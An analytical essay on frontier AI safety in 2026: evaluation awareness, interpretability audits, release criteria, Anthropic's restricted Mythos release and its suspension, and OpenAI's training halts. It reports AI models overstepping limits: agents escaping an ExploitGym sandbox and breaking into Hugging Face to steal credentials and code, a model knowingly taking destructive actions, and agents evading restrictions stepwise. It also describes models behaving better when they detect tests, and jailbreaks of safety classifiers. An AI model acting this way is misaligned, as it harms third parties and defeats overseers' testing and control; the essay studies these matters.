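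The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real work, and usually neither is true. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one 100 times. If the agent tends to fail either every time or never in a given scenario, the testers have closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and the limit rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. Customers will also ask for things that none of the 30 scenarios covers. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a caveat that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

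### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens test evidence more than a small sample does. Suppose the agent recognises 2,700 of the 3,000 runs as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. No failures in 300 runs gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, or 10,000 failures in a million runs. If the agent recognises every test, the absence of failures in testing puts no limit on its failure rate in real work. Running more tests of the same type does not help, because the agent will recognise those too.

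The testers do not know which 300 runs to count. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit in 2025. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, did so significantly more often than earlier models, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, says that evaluation awareness is significant and "not always verbalized", so discarding every transcript that mentions a test would not remove all the affected runs. Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

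A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse in the test than in real use. OpenAI studied metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Models that did more of this heeded warnings more reliably in real use than in similar tests, according to a report by RBC-Ukraine on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). Perhaps a model that thinks it is playing a game treats a warning as part of the puzzle. Testers therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse. They need a way to find out what the model takes the situation to be, and interpretability might provide one.

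### How interpretability works

Researchers treat a model's activations for each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. The farther the point lies along the "French" direction, for example, the more the model is dealing with French. The four main methods all use this idea.

A probe is used to detect one known concept in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the concept, such as deceptive and honest answers, and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1%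 of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, but the researchers still judged it inadequate as a defence.

One reason is that deception may be rare. If 1,000 out of a million answers are deceptive, the probe catches at least 950 of them, but it also flags almost 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alert in eleven is correct. That is good enough for a first filter that takes little compute, which is how OpenAI uses probes, but not for concluding that an answer is deceptive. A probe can also learn to detect something other than deception, such as the style of the deceptive examples.

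A sparse autoencoder may reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. It is a second neural network trained to rebuild each list of a model's activations from a very large dictionary of "features", using as few as possible at a time. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for deception and for security flaws in code. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, but the reconstruction accounted for only about 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features could miss dangerous reasoning.

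**Circuit tracing.** Features show what a model represents but not how it reaches an answer. To trace the steps, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. They map these contributions in an attribution graph. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which then contributed to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take hours to analyze, and a research agent may produce millions of tokens in a single run.

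**Steering.** In the Sacramento experiment, the researchers changed the model instead of only observing it. Steering is a simpler way to change a model, by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one while it runs. It can show whether a representation affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. Researchers need to compare the results with those from random directions, because any change to the activations can damage the model and make it behave strangely.

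### Interpretability in release audits

If researchers can find the direction for "this is a test", they can use steering to suppress it and repeat the test on a model that is less likely to notice. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare versions of the model from different points in training, and found that features for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger on the alignment tests. They then suppressed such representations and ran the tests again. Some of these interventions made the model misbehave more often, though Anthropic judged that it still behaved better than its predecessors. The alignment assessment fills 65 of the system card's roughly 147 pages, and 26 of those 65 cover work with the model's internals.

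That experiment showed that part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on its recognising tests, which no amount of ordinary testing could have established. But suppressing a direction may not remove all of the model's awareness of being tested, because the model may represent it in more than one way. Such an experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on how much that awareness contributes to good behaviour.

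The method became routine in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic "experimented with" attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. In April Anthropic repeated the suppression test on Claude Opus 4.7, and the model's deception rose more sharply than any earlier generation's had. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model. That may have been the right decision, but Anthropic had not said beforehand how large a rise would stop the release.

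The June assessment of Claude Mythos 5 used interpretability for a different purpose, to help explain behaviour that was already visible. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic reported that analysis of the model's internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions may be enough to correct a model that does not know it is breaking a rule, but one that knows and continues needs different training. A safety case for a research agent would also need interpretability to detect problems when the behaviour looks fine.

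### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal deception or a desire for power in a model before its release.

Anthropic had already tried a small version of such an examination. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, pleasing the systems that score models' answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is good evidence that such access helps, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because searching the training data also helped the teams.

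Testing auditors on one planted goal provides little evidence about whether they can find "most model problems". If they found five out of five planted problems without knowing in advance what they were, we could conclude with 95% confidence that they can find more than half of similar problems. Finding twenty out of twenty would put the rate above 86%, and showing a rate of 99% would take about 300 successes in a row. Read literally, Amodei's goal is therefore quite modest and testable. However, problems that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than those that emerge from training, so the results may not apply to both.

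Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become less hopeful about sparse autoencoders, one of the main interpretability methods. In March 2025 it reported using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways the detectors had not been trained on. Plain probes did almost perfectly, but detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no existing approach would give high confidence about a very capable model, and that interpretability should be one layer of protection among several.

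This contradicts Anthropic's audits less than it seems to. DeepMind's researchers knew what they were looking for, and in that situation a probe is simpler and better. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on Sonnet 4.5 to find out what had changed in the model, before anyone knew what to probe for. But Nanda's broader point holds. Published audits up to late 2026 had used interpretability to expose evaluation awareness and help explain known faults. Amodei's deadline is near, and these results are far from showing that interpretability reliably detects most problems.

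### A test that a developer could fail

Developers often promise to release a model when it is "ready", which means little unless some result would make them say no. For the research agent described above, a usable test might look like this:

- Before testing begins, the developer gives an outside assessor its claim, the permitted uses and the results that would block release.
- A red team, helped by a model at least as capable as the agent, attacks the safeguards. Release stops if more than an agreed number of attacks succeed.
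- Auditors examine 40 versions of the model, 20 of which contain a planted flaw, without knowing which are which. Release stops if they miss any of the 20 or raise many false alarms.
- Researchers suppress the agent's recognition of tests and repeat the alignment tests. Release stops if serious misbehaviour rises above an agreed limit.
- The approval lapses when the agent receives further training, new tools or wider access.

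None of this requires understanding the whole model. The numbers are debatable, but setting them early matters more than choosing them perfectly. If Anthropic had set a limit for Opus 4.7's suppression test, outsiders could have checked whether the model passed. Developers can reject their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a test with agreed limits would make the decision depend less on who makes it.

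OpenAI has suggested a simpler criterion. At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. For the first limit, they want the proof to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the company would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores, and the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges. The proposal also does not settle how to enforce the limits. Still, a developer could fail a test of monitorability, and the rest of a trustworthiness argument depends on people being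 able to monitor the model.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that any such scheme is premature. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors will fall back on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to approve. The result would be the same dangerous development "with a stamp of approval". He also objects that a rule about deployment does not address the theft of models and methods, and that a company that waits until the last moment to slow down may find it is less able to do so than it thought. He would rather restrict the use of AI in AI research now.

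His warning about pressure is persuasive, and it is a reason to decide which results would block a release before anyone knows the scores. Safety cases are still useful, because a case that fails can stop a bad release, even if one that succeeds proves less than its author hopes. The point about theft is harder to answer, since passing every test in the list above does not make a model any safer once it is stolen.

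### The argument for releasing sooner

Many people in the industry think this is the wrong standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials and experience showed what it did. Employers cannot read their employees' minds either, so they rely on references, supervision and locked doors. On this view, a model's behaviour, monitoring and a good record can justify releasing it without interpreting its internals.

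That is probably right for most uses of most models. A wrong answer from a coding assistant usually shows up when someone runs the code. But the comparisons fail for a capable research agent. Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An employee who cheats risks dismissal and works at human speed, while a developer may run thousands of copies of an agent that all share the same fault. Internal evidence becomes important when behaviour could mislead and a failure could spread before anyone noticed.

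A second argument is that developers learn things from deployment that they cannot learn in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model was more persistent than its predecessors, and it got round restrictions through sequences of steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the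 weeks that followed.

Learning by deployment worked here, and running the old tests for longer probably would not have found the problem. But OpenAI learned of it from a small, monitored group whose access it could cut off within minutes. The example therefore supports limited internal use before wider access much more than it supports an early general release. The failures also left a trace. If an agent quietly weakened an experiment and the result looked ordinary, there would be no incident to learn from. Failures can also harm people outside the developer. In the same month that OpenAI published its account, Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

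Learning by deployment also requires the developer to keep the ability to reverse a deployment. thezvi predicts in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competition will weaken this ability, because people will take humans out of the loop as soon as those humans stop contributing to the work. A company whose own research depends on an agent will find the agent hard to switch off, much as the Pentagon kept using Claude after banning it.

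The last objection is that a developer who waits to understand its models may never release anything. Each generation is harder to interpret than the one before, and Westover, who favours slowing down, accepts that a pause can last too long, delaying benefits and letting an adversary develop the technology first. The objection succeeds against a demand for complete understanding, but it is much weaker against a test with stated limits, which a developer can pass and which can vary with the stakes. An agent that only proposes experiments for people to run could pass with modest evidence. One that trains the next frontier model needs much more evidence, and its developer can keep using the weaker version while gathering it.

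## Claude Mythos Preview and release to selected customers

A developer without enough evidence for a general release can still sell its model to a few customers it trusts. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at breaking into computer systems to offer to the public. In June it released a successor that anyone could use, and three days later the US government forced that model offline.

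### The capabilities behind the decision

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model's skill with security flaws comes from its skill at programming, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find weaknesses in it. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, add that it could combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Some of the flaws were in open-source code that specialists had been examining for decades.

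The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AISI, which found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a single skill, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

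Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a chain this long. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain how a model can go from almost never completing an attack to completing it regularly.

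Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The increase from three successes to six could be luck. The newer version's results on AISI's second simulation are better evidence of progress, because it completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had solved it before.

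Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not determine whether Claude Mythos Preview could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but on a well-defended network the early failures might alert the defenders.

Anthropic argued that it should hold the model back because it had no adequate way to block misuse. While expanding access that spring, it said that general release would require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Misuse is hard to block because a defender who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to attack it can both begin by asking the model to find the program's flaws. According to WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview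 generally available, but eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class safely at scale.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the wider industry.

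Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. A job that used four million input tokens of code and 400,000 output tokens would cost $150, so the full amount could pay for roughly 670,000 such jobs. Anthropic also promised $4 million to open-source security organisations. Few of the many companies that depend on these organisations' software pay for it.

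Unauthorised users had access to the model from the first day. A small group that communicated through a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly used the model continuously for about two weeks without attacking anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems. The group had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could cut it off once it discovered the intrusion.

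The list of authorised users also grew as foreign governments and companies sought access to protect their own systems. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the government approved it. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

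The growth of the list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic had released a Mythos-class model to the public.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model and differ mainly in their classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Fable 5 has strong cybersecurity classifiers, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because its users are supposed to be defenders.

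Fable 5's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many probably harmless requests too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". A user who finds a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, may then get help only with the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

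Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from having no adequate safeguards to selling a public version in less than three months. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and that the US government, AISI and private companies had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic said one would probably turn up eventually. Its safety argument was therefore that misuse would be expensive and that the company would detect most of it quickly.

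### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Researchers at Amazon, which is both a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to White House officials and then to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Jassy reportedly stressed that other developers' models worried him too. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

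The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Amodei had refused to act and that the government imposed controls reluctantly.

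The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter it received at 5:21 p.m. that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to disable the models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

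The Commerce Department imposed the restriction, and Anthropic complied by suspending the models worldwide. Because the restriction covered foreign employees, it also affected internal deployment, which a ban on release alone would not have done. Anthropic's American staff could in principle have kept using the models.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells an individual company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick applied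 these powers to foreigners from every country, including allies.

It is doubtful that answering a user's prompt is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to such use.

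The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could extract some of Fable's abilities without seeing the weights, through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the authority "plausible". One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Anthropic itself complied, and a company facing criminal penalties cannot easily wait for a court to settle the question.

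### Whether the jailbreak justified it

The Amazon researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and repair its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and reported that all eight it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

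On this jailbreak, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The government has not published a technical case against it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not a phone call. He confirmed that there had been no review across government departments. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before launch.

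The government's broader worry was more reasonable. Anthropic had spent two months describing this class of model as too dangerous to release, and it admitted that its new safeguards could fail. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and should have moved to fix the problem or pause access. The Glasswing list had already caused alarm, so the jailbreak may have triggered the controls without being the main reason for them. Sacks denied that the controls had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute.

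A licence rule for foreigners was poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. The rule stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and what standard others would have to meet.

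### What ended the suspension

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

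Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

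These promises probably mattered at least as much as the classifier, which blocked one jailbreak technique. Blocking it removed little danger if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave users nothing new, and would not have been enough if the government was right that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, but its simplicity would raise its score on ease of use. The scale will therefore settle disputes only if governments and developers also agree on how to weigh the criteria.

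Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its most capable public model because of the suspension, just after it filed confidentially for its stock market listing. Cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The suspension was a rare case in which someone outside a developer stopped a frontier model after release, and the government did it within hours. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share models voluntarily.

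### OpenAI, Google and wider access

OpenAI was affected immediately. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It hoped to make the models broadly available within weeks. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

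When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it restricted the model by capability, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5, and kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Nine weeks later it released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to the whole model, which is closer to how Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

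Anthropic gave access by invitation for six months before it let security teams apply. On 6 October it opened a verification programme with three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme includes Mythos 5.1, and the original Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. The public received a model of the same class well before most security professionals could apply for one with fewer restrictions.

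### What limited release can and cannot do

A limited release keeps a dangerous capability away from people the developer has not vetted, and gives defenders time to fix their software. It also makes distillation harder, because strangers cannot send the model millions of questions. If a customer turns out to be untrustworthy, the developer can withdraw access.

The head start lasts only until another developer releases a similar model, and finding a flaw takes less time than getting every hospital or water company to install the fix. A few months can be enough to protect a large technology company that updates its own servers, but a small supplier running old software may still be exposed when the capability becomes public. Adding partners gets more flaws fixed, but it also increases the number of employees and contractors who could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

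The developer also decides who gets protected first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, which included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but not all of their competitors. Two other partners, Google and Amazon, had invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power. These choices made sense if the aim was to protect widely used software quickly, but they gave some companies an advantage that their competitors could not buy. Government approval of the list adds a check on security, but it also gives officials a way to reward friendly companies.

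Releasing the model only to selected customers doesn't limit how the developer's own staff and research agents use it. Unless the company's internal security is good, someone could also steal the weights and use the model without being an approved customer.

A developer can still earn money from a model it restricts. Anthropic charged Glasswing members once their credits ran out, and it could sell the same underlying model to the public, with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. Even valued at full price, the $100 million in credits equaled only about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A limited release therefore costs a developer much less than a pause, so it is easier to choose under commercial pressure.

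### Was it marketing?

Some critics thought that Anthropic exaggerated the danger to advertise the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page model card for a product that most people could not buy, which it had never done before. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound very good, and Anthropic was about to ask investors for money. It also began selling a public version after nine weeks. Limiting a release to a small group of customers may also suit a developer that is short of computing power.

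The critics' strongest argument, described by Epoch AI, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. If they are right, Anthropic's model was less exceptional than the announcement suggested. But a few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because criminals need time to adopt new tools, companies may not disclose attacks, and Glasswing's members were repairing flaws during that time.

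AISI's results are harder to dismiss as advertising, because AISI ran the tests itself and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack. American security agencies also wanted the model while their government was in court against Anthropic. The warnings hurt Anthropic in June, when officials took them seriously enough to shut down its best product. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other developers' models as threats to national security, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

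The evidence supports a real advance in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but not Anthropic's most alarming account of what the model could do to well-defended systems. The publicity was also valuable to Anthropic, which surely knew that. Whether the restrictions were proportionate matters more than Anthropic's motives, and outsiders could judge that better if the company had said in April what evidence about the safeguards would be enough for a general release.

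## OpenAI's training halts after its agents breached outside systems

A developer that limits a model's release can still train the model and use it internally. But after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its training and internal research several times, with the last halt ending on 1 October. A postponed launch doesn't necessarily slow work on future models, but these halts slowed OpenAI's work on both its next models and its products.

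### The breach and the warnings before it

The breach began during a safety test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a flawed program to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that are present in its customers' versions and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the breach, but GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model, also took part.

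On 8 July the agents got out through an unknown flaw in an internal service and began searching outside sites for help with the exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained login details and copied private code and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this behaviour to exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things the longer they worked.

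Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

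OpenAI had passed up several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, according to its technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the internal service and brought it down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

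Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some signs that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on. The failures to act are more troubling. On 27 June the responders knew roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. Better detection would not have helped much without a rule that runs must stop when agents behave this way.

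### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI has described five halts, some of which overlapped.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | ExploitGym; all work with the research model and its derivatives; frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet | Jobs that OpenAI cleared one by one | New controls for each job; the research model stayed locked away |
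| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Other research that met the new controls | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra training and tests that met them | A move to the more secure environments, with safety work first in line |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
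| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Attacks on OpenAI's own defences by teams of its agents | Repairs to the weaknesses those agents found, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was regularly briefing the foundation's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. Its announcements do not name the people who ordered a halt or approved a restart. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of the breach, but no outsider is known to have checked whether OpenAI had met its own conditions before any of the restarts.

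The two-week pause is the best known of the five and was narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause only in reinforcement learning and does not mention one in pretraining. The disruption lasted well beyond those two weeks. On the day of the announcement, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal," as quoted by Forkast.

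OpenAI had said in August that before starting the largest run, it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment through smaller runs. When it announced the restart, it said that new safety and security requirements were in place but did not publish what the smaller runs had shown. The results may have been reassuring, but OpenAI never said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had waited for that evidence or only for the engineering work to be finished.

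OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The two-week pause and the September halt took up 25 of the 74 days between 19 July and 1 October, or about a third, though they did not stop the same work. OpenAI could evidently withstand a halt of a few weeks, since it released Astra during that period and the model, on thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, impressed customers enough to hurt Anthropic's sales.

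### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

The finding about Astra was separate from the breach, in which Astra took no part. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Without waiting for proof, it paused Astra work that fell short of the new security rules and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

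Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the halt perhaps the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public for a similar reason in April, so what was new was that OpenAI slowed its model's development as well as its release.

By 1 September, Astra had worked with experts to find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system, and had turned them into working attacks. In a separate test, it found and used two more. OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release.

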